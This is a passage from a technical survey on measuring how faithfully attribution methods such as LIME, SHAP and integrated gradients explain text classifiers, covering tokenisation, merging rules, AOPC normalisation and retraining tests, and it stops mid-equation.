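Prompted classifiers may also split the label they produce into several tokens. The label's probability is usually calculated by multiplying the tokens' probabilities, but this overrates a label that is also the beginning of a longer word. In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) give an example from speech translation into Italian. The system chose "studentessa" (a female student), but multiplication gave this word a probability of 0.899 and "studente", its first token, 0.908. Once they took into account whether a new word would follow, the probability of "studente" fell to 0.004. Such reversals were rare in their data, and a classifier's developer can prevent them by choosing labels so that none is the beginning of another.

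Punctuation can be evidence, so it makes sense to treat each mark as its own unit. If annotators highlighted only words, the researcher can leave punctuation out of the comparison with their highlights but keep it in the faithfulness test.

For Chinese, Japanese, Thai and other languages written without spaces between words, the researcher has to choose one word-segmentation program and use it for every classifier. Its word boundaries will not always match the tokeniser's. For the Chinese phrase 不好吃 ("not tasty"), a segmenter might return 不 ("not") and 好吃 ("tasty"), while a tokeniser returns 不好 and 吃. Proportional division would give half of the first token's score to "not" and half to "tasty", with no evidence that the model treated them equally. Treating the whole phrase as one unit avoids that guess, but the effect of the negation can then no longer be measured separately. Where many tokens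 cross word boundaries, a study should repeat the comparison with a second segmenter.

### Choosing a merging rule

The rule in step 4 can change which word comes first. These are the results for the split version of "unpalatable" when the researcher removes whole words:

| Rule | "Bland" | "Unpalatable" | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
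| Maximum | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

Only the two sums recover the word-level model's ranking. The mean lowers the score of any word whose importance the tokeniser has split across several pieces, and the maximum counts only the strongest piece. The mean and the maximum both put "bland" first, so the falls are 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0.

Suppose the tokeniser also splits "food" into "fo", which adds 0.5, and "od", which subtracts 0.5. Removing the whole word still changes nothing, so its summed score of zero is correct. Summing absolute values gives 1.0, which puts "food" first and cuts comprehensiveness to 0.65. Taking the maximum also puts "food" first and gives a comprehensiveness of 0.60. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a rule that adds only the positive scores, which would rank "food" second and give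 a comprehensiveness of 0.80. Absolute values can show that a model is sensitive to parts of a word, but they poorly predict the effect of removing the whole word.

Summing token scores into word scores also keeps the total the same, so the completeness check still works for integrated gradients, Shapley values and other methods whose scores add up to a change in the output.

Gradient norms have no such total to preserve, and because they are never negative, summing them favours words with more tokens. If every token gets a random score between 0 and 1, a three-token word outranks a one-token word 96% of the time by sum, 75% by maximum and 50% by mean. The mean is fairer in this test, although it penalises a word whose importance is divided among its tokens. For norms, a study should report results under at least two merging rules. It should also draw one random baseline score per word, because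 summing random token scores would favour split words too.

The same choice arises for longer units. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores to score sentences, so that long sentences don't score higher just because they have more tokens. The rule does not always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) combines token scores into one score for each worked example in a prompt, and finds the same overall trends with the sum and the maximum.

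### Scoring whole words from the start

Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP do not need a merging rule if they mask whole words instead of tokens. Masking whole words can give different scores from merging token scores. Suppose a classifier's output for the negative class rises by 0.90 only when the text contains "not" and both fragments of "palatable", "palat" and "able". The three tokens are equally necessary, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.30. Adding the fragments' values gives 0.60 for "palatable", compared with 0.30 for "not". If SHAP masks whole words, each word gets 0.45, which seems right because neither has any effect without the other. The result would be the same for any tokeniser, provided the classifier responded to the words in the same way.

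In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved that the two approaches agree when the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of inputs, and the groups are statistically independent. Neither condition is realistic for a neural network that processes sentences. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) shows that only interactions among three or more inputs contribute to the difference between the approaches. If the classifier needed only "not" and "palat", for example, both approaches would give each word 0.45.

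Masking words also leaves fewer combinations to test. The three tokens in the example have eight combinations, while the two words have four. *The Query Channel* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of model calls, finer tokenisation leaves more combinations to explore and may make faithful explanations harder to recover. If two classifiers get the same number of calls, the one whose tokeniser splits more words may get noisier explanations.

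The experiments in *More Than Words* support direct scoring, though they used sentences as the units. They covered four transformers and three datasets: IMDb reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles with a neutral or promotional tone. In all 12 combinations, infidelity (the share of the text removed before the label changes) was lower when SHAP dropped whole sentences than when the researchers added up token scores. For BERT on IMDb, it was 61% with whole sentences and 68% with summed token scores.

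The stability of sentence scores across repeated runs, described earlier, also depended on scoring the sentences directly. When sentence scores were summed from token scores instead, they overlapped less from run to run than the token scores did in eight of 12 combinations. An average IMDb review has ten sentences, which form 1,024 possible subsets, and SHAP's budget of about 2,068 was enough to cover them all.

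*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) likewise found that perturbation methods were much more reliable on word-based tasks when they altered segments aligned with words. Merging fine-grained scores afterwards did not have the same benefit.

Captum, a widely used explanation library, supports direct scoring for generative models. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe features that may be tokens, words, phrases or sentences. Their example prompt mentions the city of Palm Coast in Florida. Replacing "Palm" alone would name a city that does not exist, so the user can replace the full name with another city's. The user can also group the city with the state and give them one score.

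Gradient methods cannot drop a word in this way, so they still need a rule for merging token scores. A study that compares them with LIME or SHAP should therefore also run LIME or SHAP on tokens and merge the scores. If LIME outperforms gradient methods only when it masks whole words, its advantage may come from the choice of units.

### Sentences as units

Removing scattered words can produce text unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tested whether removing sentences causes less disruption in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. From each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, they removed either one sentence or as many random words as that sentence contained. They then compared BERT's representations of the original and shortened passages using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution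 must move to match another. The distance was 4.1 when they removed a sentence and 8.6 when they removed random words.

They then trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to tell altered passages from originals. Using BERT's representations, it was 81% accurate when five words were missing and 57% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance, when one sentence was missing. For RoBERTa, the figures were 86% and 70%. So even when the same units are removed from the text, the result may be more unusual for one classifier than for another.

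Rychener and colleagues also tested their sentence method on QUACKIE, a benchmark based on whether a passage can answer a question. It treats the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation. The scores below measure the overlap with that sentence, as a percentage, for a classifier and a question-answering model:

| Method | Altered texts | Classifier | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|---|
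| Removing whole sentences | 10 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| LIME on words, summed | 10 | 37.7 | 38.5 |
| LIME on words, summed | 100 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| Gradient, summed | None | 74.7 | 91.1 |
| Gradient, maximum | None | 66.3 | 80.8 |
| Random | None | 24.6 | 25.4 |

Removing sentences worked far better than LIME, even when LIME had ten times as many altered texts. On the question-answering model, though, a single gradient with its token scores summed did slightly better than removing sentences. The merging rule changed the gradient's results by eight to ten points, but for LIME with 100 altered texts, the maximum was within two points of the sum. For integrated gradients on the question-answering model, the maximum was slightly better than the sum. The benchmark suits sentence methods because its correct answers are whole sentences. It also assumes that the model relies on the sentence containing the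 answer.

*More Than Words* found more mixed results when it compared explanations across seeds. With SHAP, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more between two trained models than the top quarter of tokens on IMDb and the medical abstracts, by 5 to 22 percentage points, but less on Wikipedia, by 4 to 25 points. In the test with an untrained classification head, where less overlap is better, sentences did better in 10 of 12 combinations with SHAP, while tokens did better in 10 of 12 with integrated gradients.

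Sentence rankings are more stable than token rankings partly because there are fewer sentences to rank. The top quarter of an eight-sentence abstract is two sentences, so two random rankings would have the same top quarter once in 28 times. Two random rankings of a hundred tokens would almost never have the same top 25.

Tokens also had much lower infidelity. For BERT on IMDb with SHAP, changing the label required removing 15% of the text when the units were tokens and 61% when they were sentences. Removing a sentence also removes its unimportant words, so this gap was partly inevitable. A researcher cannot compare one classifier's score for tokens with another's for sentences.

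The human study in *More Than Words* asked people to label texts with no highlights, with highlighted words or with highlighted sentences. The highlights covered up to 10% of the text. These were the participants' accuracies:

| Highlights | IMDb | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

On IMDb, people did best without any explanation. The paper calls sentences significantly more effective than tokens, but its accuracy tests do not support this. The *p*-values were 0.03 for IMDb and 0.10 for Wikipedia, both above the threshold of 0.017 after correcting for multiple comparisons. Each participant labelled 50 texts, so the 650 to 750 answers per condition on IMDb came from only 13 to 15 people. The tests treated answers from the same person as independent, which makes the evidence weaker than the *p*-values suggest.

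The merging rule may also have put the word highlights at a disadvantage. The researchers averaged the scores of each word's fragments, so a word such as "ailments", which BERT splits into three, would have needed high scores on all three to stand out.

Sentences are too coarse for many comparisons because a short review may have only one. Rychener and colleagues suggest that words may suit tweets and other short texts, and paragraphs may suit very long ones. They also note that sentences supply context. In one film review, LIME highlighted "worst", while the sentence explanation showed that the writer meant the worst villain, not the worst screenplay.

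### Units chosen by the user

*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that lets users group words as they like. The tool removes these groups from a prompt, samples ten responses from a language model for each altered version, and uses the share of responses with a given answer as the model's output. SHAP then scores the groups.

In their example, a model advises a customer who dislikes raw meat not to eat at a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. A user started with whole sentences as units, then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish" within the highest-scoring sentences. The explanation's faithfulness score rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

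Larger groups can inflate a faithfulness score. If a user put all of "Bland and unpalatable food" into one group, removing it would lower the output by 1.0, giving a perfect comprehensiveness score of 1.0. CafGa prevents this by plotting the fall in output against the percentage of words removed, not the percentage of groups. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is 0.50 for the single group and 0.78 for the four words as separate groups.

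In a small user study, ten people made explanations with CafGa, and four experts compared these with the output of two automatic methods. The experts chose the human-made explanations as the most helpful 64% of the time, but this does not establish that custom units are more faithful.

A user who regroups the words after seeing an explanation is also tuning that explanation. In a comparison of classifiers, this would favour whichever one received more attention. The researcher should fix the groups before computing any scores, or ask someone who has not seen the explanations to choose them, and then use the same groups for every classifier.

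## Scoring faithfulness across different models

Two classifiers can receive different faithfulness scores for equally good explanations, even if a researcher removes the same words from both. The usual score is AOPC, the average fall in a model's output as words are removed one at a time. Edin and colleagues (ACL 2025) show that the highest and lowest AOPC a model can reach depend on how it combines its inputs. Researchers can therefore use raw scores to rank explanation methods on one model, but not to rank models. Eleven earlier studies in leading venues compared raw scores between models, including *Enjoy the Salience*, a transformer study discussed in the first section.

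### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Consider two linear models that read four words and add up a weight for each word present. The "spread" model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the "concentrated" model has weights of 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0 for the full text, and in both cases the weights are exact attributions. These are the falls in output when the highest-weighted words go first:

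| Words removed | Spread model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (mean) | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The concentrated model also has the better sufficiency score, 0.35 against 0.50 (lower is better). Both models' explanations are perfectly faithful, so the concentrated model scores better only because it relies on fewer words. Edin and colleagues accept that this may be desirable, but argue that researchers should measure it separately.

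Interactions between words also change the limits. In one example, an "OR" model adds 0.7 if at least one of the first two words is present, and 0.3 if at least one of the last two is. An "AND" model adds the same amounts only if both words of a pair are present. No set of word weights describes either model exactly, so Edin and colleagues tried all 24 orders in which the four words can be removed. The highest possible comprehensiveness is 0.60 for the OR model, because removing one word of a pair changes nothing, and 0.925 for the AND model, because removing one word cancels the whole pair. The best possible sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.325 for the OR model and 0.65 for the AND model.

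Scores also depend on which model output is used. Sun computes both measures from log-probabilities, which can fall without limit, whereas a probability can fall by at most 1. The log-probability falls by 2.3 when the probability drops from 0.9 to 0.09, and by 4.6 when it drops from 0.9 to 0.009. Two models whose probabilities both fall close to zero can therefore have very different scores.

Other removal tests probably have similar problems. Edin and colleagues suspect that counting how many words must be removed before the label changes also favours models that rely on few words. If the label changed when the output fell below 0.5, the concentrated model's label would change after one word was removed and the spread model's after two.

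### Normalising by the lower and upper limits

Their solution is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could achieve for that model and text:

$$
\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}.
$$

The best possible ordering now has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 for every model. If an attribution method ranked the spread model's words in their original order, its AOPC would be 0.575. The limits are 0.50 and 0.75, so the normalised score would be (0.575 − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50) = 0.30.

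The equation in the paper appears to contain a misprint, which is also in the published ACL version. It subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which makes every score 1 too low, so the example would score −0.70. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the lower limit, as above.

An exhaustive search for the limits tries every ordering of the words, about 479 million for 12 words. But the model's output depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed. Twelve words have only 4,096 subsets, so a program that stores the output for each subset can find the exact limits with at most 4,096 predictions, although this number doubles with every extra word.

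For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only the *B* most promising orderings:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend each ordering in the beam by every word it has not yet removed, and add the resulting fall in output to its total.
3. Keep the *B* orderings with the highest totals.
4. Repeat until no words remain, then divide the best total by the number of words.

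A second run keeps the lowest totals to find the lower limit. To choose *B*, the researcher starts at 1 and doubles it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits.

A beam that is too small can miss the true limits. In the OR model, removing any single word changes nothing, so a beam of one picks its first word arbitrarily. If it starts with the third word, it removes the fourth next, because that gives an immediate fall of 0.3. It then reports an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. A beam of three would always find the correct limit. When the search misses the limits, a good explanation can score above 1, so a score above 1 is a useful sign that the search has failed.

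With a beam of size *B*, the search takes about *BN*² predictions for *N* words, compared with *N* for a raw score. With a beam of five, the search for BERT on an A100 graphics processor took about a minute for a 100-token text and ten minutes for a 512-token text. That beam was large enough for most datasets, but AG News needed a beam of 1,000, or about 1.4 million predictions for a 37-word article. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG News classifiers respond only when several words are removed together, as in the OR model, but they have not tested this. The limits are the same for every attribution method, so a researcher needs to find them only once for each model and text.

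### How much normalisation changes

Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods, including attention, integrated gradients and LIME, to 12 public models on five datasets. The models were versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2, and the tasks were to identify sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another.

On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit on comprehensiveness was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDb and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 might therefore be close to perfect for RoBERTa and poor for BERT. The models differ in training data as well as architecture, so architecture alone may not explain the gap.

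The next table compares the raw and normalised rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
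| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

A correlation of τ means that a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs changed places. For sufficiency on Yelp, normalisation reversed about 27% of the pairs of models but only 1.5% of the pairs of methods. It changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of methods in nine of the ten comparisons. The effect on comprehensiveness was small for the three sentiment datasets, where at most 7% of the pairs of models changed places. The very low correlation for AG News comes from only three models, so a few reversals can produce it.

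Normalisation matters less for long texts. If we add 96 irrelevant words to each linear model's text, comprehensiveness becomes 0.990 for the spread model and 0.996 for the concentrated one, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.15 to 0.006. Edin and colleagues suggest this is why normalisation changed the rankings more on short reviews than on long ones.

Normalisation shifts and stretches all methods' scores equally for a single text and model, so the methods keep their order on that text. The order of their averages across texts can still change, because normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose method P scores 0.60 and 0.10 on two texts and method Q scores 0.50 and 0.15. P has the higher average. If the limits are 0 and 0.8 for the first text and 0 and 0.2 for the second, the normalised averages are 0.63 for P and 0.69 for Q. A text whose limits almost coincide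 can dominate an average, so a study should report how many such texts it has.

Normalisation also doesn't remove the need for common units. In the earlier example, "Bland and unpalatable food", perfect attributions score 1 whether or not the tokeniser splits "unpalatable" into three fragments. But a method that wrongly ranks "food" first and everything else correctly has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.55 with whole words and 0.62 with fragments.

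Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On longer Yelp reviews, the best method, DecompX, had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDb. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's internal workings fit the assumptions of attribution methods less well than BERT's do. However, the two models also have different tokenisers, and each result comes from one trained model, so tokenisation or the random seed could also explain the gap.

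The normalised score does not seem to have become standard, and there seems to be little published criticism of it. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, still uses unnormalised AOPC.

### Comparison with random explanations

Zhao and Aletras divided each score by the score for random attributions, which takes far less computation than searching for limits. The four small models show how well this works with AOPC:

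| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random order | Highest AOPC | Highest ÷ random | Random order after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Concentrated | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| OR | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 1.11 | 0.67 |

Dividing by the random score still leaves a perfect ordering with a score between 1.11 and 1.44, depending on the model, so scores are not comparable across models. With the normalised score, a random ordering gets 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model, so a useless method would look twice as faithful on the AND model.

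A researcher who has found the upper limit can avoid both problems by calculating (AOPC − random) / (upper limit − random). A random ordering then scores 0 and the best ordering scores 1 on every model. The word ordering that had a normalised score of 0.30 on the spread model would score −0.40, which clearly shows it was worse than chance.

Reporting the random score is worthwhile even without rescaling. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) gives AOPC for two models of tabular data. On a model of phone prices, the best method scores 0.980 and random orderings score 0.666. On a model of retail orders, the scores are 0.412 and 0.325. The best scores are 1.47 and 1.27 times the random ones, so the two models differ much less in this ratio than in their raw scores. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of models that read brain activity, also reports AOPC relative to random,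 which showed that one set of averaged explanations was only marginally better than chance.

### Unnatural inputs

All these scores depend on a model's outputs for texts with missing words, and the model may never have seen such texts in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives a simple example. Suppose a BERT model learns to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing any word with a mask token produces the same input, a lone mask, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. The model's output for this input depends largely on the model's initial weights and hyperparameters, and so does any explanation based on that output.

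Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, training ten seeds of each. They removed random words and measured how far accuracy fell, taking a smaller fall as a sign of a more natural input. The two best methods were replacing the words with mask tokens and blocking the model's attention to them. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using mask tokens for BERT on SST2, and deleting the words was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Edin and colleagues followed these findings for every model except GPT-2, where they had to use the end-of-text token. GPT-2's comprehensiveness and sufficiency on SNLI were similar, and they suspect that this token disrupts the model whichever word it replaces.

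A better solution is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text, with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words. It also almost eliminated the differences between removal methods.

The explanations' scores often became worse. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points for LIME and for a local search that looks directly for the words whose removal lowers the output most:

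| Dataset | LIME, standard training | LIME, trained on gaps | Search, standard training | Search, trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 88.0 | 86.2 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 72.8 | 47.8 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 27.0 |

Hase and colleagues warn against taking LIME's higher scores on standard models as evidence that those models are easier to explain, because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal sharply lowers the model's confidence. The search results support this warning. If we treat the search score as a rough upper limit, LIME reached 71% of it on the standard BoolQ models and 76% on those trained on gaps, and 90% and 92% on FEVER. Most of LIME's apparent decline therefore came from a lower limit on what any explanation could score. SNLI was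 an exception, where LIME's share of the limit fell from 93% to 87%.

Normalisation alone would not solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because the search for the limits uses the same damaged texts. A normalised score near 1 also would not prove that an explanation is faithful in a broader sense, since the ordering found by the beam search scores 1 by definition. Researchers can also build attribution methods around such a score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) trains one to optimise a removal-based measure for image classifiers, and that method came first on three of four models.

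### Retraining after removal

Another approach is to remove the highlighted words from the whole dataset and train a new model on what is left. If the words were important, the new model should perform worse than one trained on texts with random words missing. This test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), comes from computer vision. Because the new model is trained on texts with gaps, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar.

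Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that ROAR fails when a text contains redundant evidence. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation might highlight only "great". If "great" is masked, a new model can still learn from "liked", so its performance hardly falls. Their recursive version masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, and explains the new model's predictions before masking the next 10%. In this example, the second explanation should highlight "liked".

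One faithfulness score is based on a plot of performance against the share of tokens masked. The plot has one curve for masking random tokens and another for masking the tokens the explanation highlights. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area between the random curve and a horizontal line at the performance with every token masked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is 0.90 with no tokens masked and 0.50 with all of them masked. With half masked, it is 0.80 for random tokens and 0.65 for highlighted ones. If straight lines join these points, the two areas are 0.075 and 0.25, so the score is 30%. A random explanation would score zero on average.

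These are some of the scores, as percentages averaged over five seeds, for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa:

| Dataset | Gradient norm, LSTM | Gradient norm, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 35.1 |
| SST | 7.6 | 26.1 | 37.8 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | 50.7 | −13.9 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-3 (artificial stories with questions) | 73.0 | 34.0 | 25.9 | −27.9 |

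With both methods, RoBERTa scores higher than the LSTM on IMDb and SNLI but lower on bAbI-3. On SST, which model scores higher depends on the method. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients used a zero baseline, which worked badly for BERT in the earlier tests of settings, so a different baseline might change its results.

Retraining can also leak the label. If an explanation highlights "bad" in negative reviews, removing the highlighted words leaves "bad" only in positive ones, and the retrained model can learn that "bad" means positive. According to Madsen and colleagues, this can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but not more.

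A more basic limitation is that every step produces a new model, so the score describes an architecture trained on a task rather than the particular model an organisation has deployed. With masking in steps of 10% and five seeds, each attribution method also needs about 50 additional training runs per dataset and architecture. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a model once on masked texts, then applies the same recursive test without retraining and checks that each masked text resembles the training data.

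### Planting evidence with a known importance

Bastings and colleagues tested explanations without removing tokens. They inserted artificial tokens that decided the label, then measured the share of the highest-scored tokens that were inserted ones. A perfect explanation scores 1 on every model, so there are no model-specific limits to find. Each inserted token is also a single entry in the vocabulary, so no tokeniser can split it.

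The test works only if the model uses the planted tokens, and the accuracies given earlier confirm that it does. Bastings and colleagues also put some of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not treat every text containing a planted token as a special case. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

Averaged over their nine tests, these are the shares of planted tokens that three methods found:

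| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gradient multiplied by the input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 0.61 | 0.98 |

LIME's results suggest that the two architectures are about equally easy to explain, but each gradient method gives one of them much better scores, as it did on SST2.

The share of planted tokens found doesn't measure how far down the ranking the missed ones are. For the LSTM on toxic comments, the L2 norm found 56% of the ordered pairs' tokens and the mean gradient found 60%. But to find both tokens in a pair, a user would have to read the top 13 tokens on average with the L2 norm and the top 21 with the mean gradient.

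Madsen and colleagues consider planted evidence the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed, but warn that a model may behave very differently on texts without it. A method that finds two artificial tokens may still fail to explain how a model weighs praise against criticism in a long review.

### Which measure to use

The best measure depends on what the researcher wants to compare:

| Comparison | Suitable measure | Reason |
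|---|---|---|
| Methods on one model | Raw AOPC with the random score | All the methods share the same limits |
| Particular trained models | Normalised AOPC with the random score | It corrects for each model's limits |
| Trained models with long texts or large beams | Ratio to random, with limits for a sample of texts | A full search would take too long |
| Architectures that are cheap to train | Recursive retraining | It measures typical behaviour over several training runs |
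| Ability to reveal a known type of shortcut | Planted tokens | The right answer is known |

For particular trained models, it is best to include texts with missing words in every model's fine-tuning. If the models are already in use, this would change the models the researcher wants to explain. Mask tokens are then a reasonable choice if all the models have them.

Even a well-scaled measure assesses only one property of an explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if a review contains "great" or "superb", and 0.3 if it contains "funny". The review contains all three words, and each explanation may highlight only one. Keeping only "great" gives an output of 0.7, while keeping only "funny" gives 0.3, so "great" scores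 better on sufficiency. But removing "great" changes nothing, because "superb" remains, while removing "funny" lowers the output by 0.3, so "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness. Before computing any scores, a researcher should decide whether the explanation is meant to show which words were enough for the prediction or which were necessary for it.

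## Putting the controls together and auditing a published comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether attribution methods explain a fine-tuned BERT more faithfully than an LSTM when both classify short film reviews. Tuning, preprocessing, tokenisation and the scale of the score could each produce a difference, so the study has to control all four at once. No published study seems to have done this, so the plan below is a proposal, although earlier experiments support most of its parts.

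### A plan for one study

The researcher first defines "more faithfully" to mean that explanations identify the words that were necessary for the prediction, so comprehensiveness is the right measure. The study uses three attribution methods: the L2 norm of the gradient, integrated gradients and LIME. In tests with planted tokens, different methods favoured different architectures, so a result from one method would be weak evidence about the architectures themselves.

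1. Before training anything, write down the cleaning procedure, the hyperparameter ranges, the attribution settings and the smallest difference that would matter, for example 0.05.
2. Train both classifiers on BERT's subword tokens, and add copies of the training texts with words masked.
3. Try 20 random configurations of each classifier, each with a new seed. If the curve of expected validation performance is still rising steeply for either one, extend both searches.
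4. Retrain the best configuration of each classifier with ten new seeds and keep every model.
5. Explain the same test texts with all three methods on all 20 models, after checking on each classifier that LIME and integrated gradients have converged.
6. Merge the token scores into word scores, remove whole words, and normalise comprehensiveness by each model's own limits. Record the score for random explanations too.
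7. Average over the texts to get one score per model and method, and compare the ten BERT scores with the ten LSTM scores.

Training the 20 configurations and ten retrained models for each of two classifiers takes 60 runs. Atanasova and colleagues report average training times that seem to be for single runs on one graphics processor. On a set of about 22,000 tweets, BERT took 9.4 minutes and their LSTM took 3.8. On the 549,000 sentence pairs of e-SNLI, BERT took 245 minutes and the LSTM took 377. At those speeds, 60 runs would take less than seven hours on the tweets and about 13 days on e-SNLI.

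Explaining the models also takes time. With 1,000 test texts, 20 models and 1,000 altered copies per text, LIME needs 20 million predictions. A beam search for the limits, with a beam width of five and 20 words per text, needs about 40 million more. On a small dataset, this may take more computation than training the models.

### What each comparison isolates

The 60 runs show whether the two tuned classifiers differ, but not why. The researcher can find out more by adding conditions that change one thing at a time:

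| Comparison | What differs | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned LSTM and LSTM with default settings | Tuning | 10 |
| Tuned BERT and BERT with default settings | Tuning | 10 |
| LSTM on subwords and LSTM on whole words, both tuned | Tokeniser | 30 |
| BERT and the same transformer trained from random weights, both tuned | Pretraining | 30 |
| LSTM and the transformer trained from random weights, both tuned | Architecture | None |

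The complete set takes 140 runs. Even when BERT and the LSTM read the same tokens, pretraining gives BERT knowledge of language that the LSTM lacks, so a difference between the two could come from that knowledge rather than from the architecture. For the tokeniser comparison, both LSTMs should start with random embeddings, because pretrained vectors for whole words would add a second difference between them.

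Suppose the normalised comprehensiveness is 0.70 for the tuned BERT, 0.65 for the tuned LSTM and 0.60 for the LSTM with default settings. A study that tuned only BERT would report a gap of 0.10, and half of that gap would come from the unequal tuning.

### When the classifiers cannot share a tokeniser

Replacing a pretrained encoder's tokeniser also changes its embeddings, as in the French experiment described earlier. There are three ways to avoid the replacement.

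The plan above uses the simplest control for tokenisation, which is to train the LSTM on the encoder's subwords. Comparing these results with the LSTM's results on whole words will show whether using subwords lowers its accuracy. This control is a proposal, since no study seems to have tested how well it removes the effect of tokenisation on faithfulness.

Another option is to compare pretrained models that share a vocabulary. BERT and its smaller version DistilBERT normally do, as do RoBERTa and DistilRoBERTa. Zafar and colleagues tested both pairs, with these infidelity percentages for SHAP (lower is better):

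| Dataset | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 60 | 52 | 54 | 43 |
| SST2 film-review sentences | 22 | 30 | 25 | 27 |

The smaller models did better on headlines and worse on film reviews. The tokeniser cannot have caused the gaps within each pair, though the seed could have. This option is useful for studying model size but not for comparing an LSTM with a transformer, unless someone has pretrained an LSTM with the same vocabulary.

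The researcher can also repeat the analysis on texts that neither tokeniser splits, though no study seems to have tested this proposal either. It is practical only for short texts. Zhao and Aletras found that RoBERTa's tokeniser split 7.6% of English words. If splits were independent, about 26% of 17-word sentences would contain no split words, but fewer than one in a million 179-word reviews would.

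Texts whose words the tokeniser leaves whole use more common words, which may make them easier to classify and explain. The researcher should compare them with split texts of similar length and difficulty. If the gap between classifiers is the same in both groups, splits in the test texts probably don't cause it. The classifiers were still trained on texts with split words, so this test cannot rule out every effect of the tokeniser.

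### How many retrained models are enough

Suppose the average faithfulness scores of two classifiers differ by *d* = 0.05, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of *s* = 0.04. With *n* retrained models of each classifier,

$$
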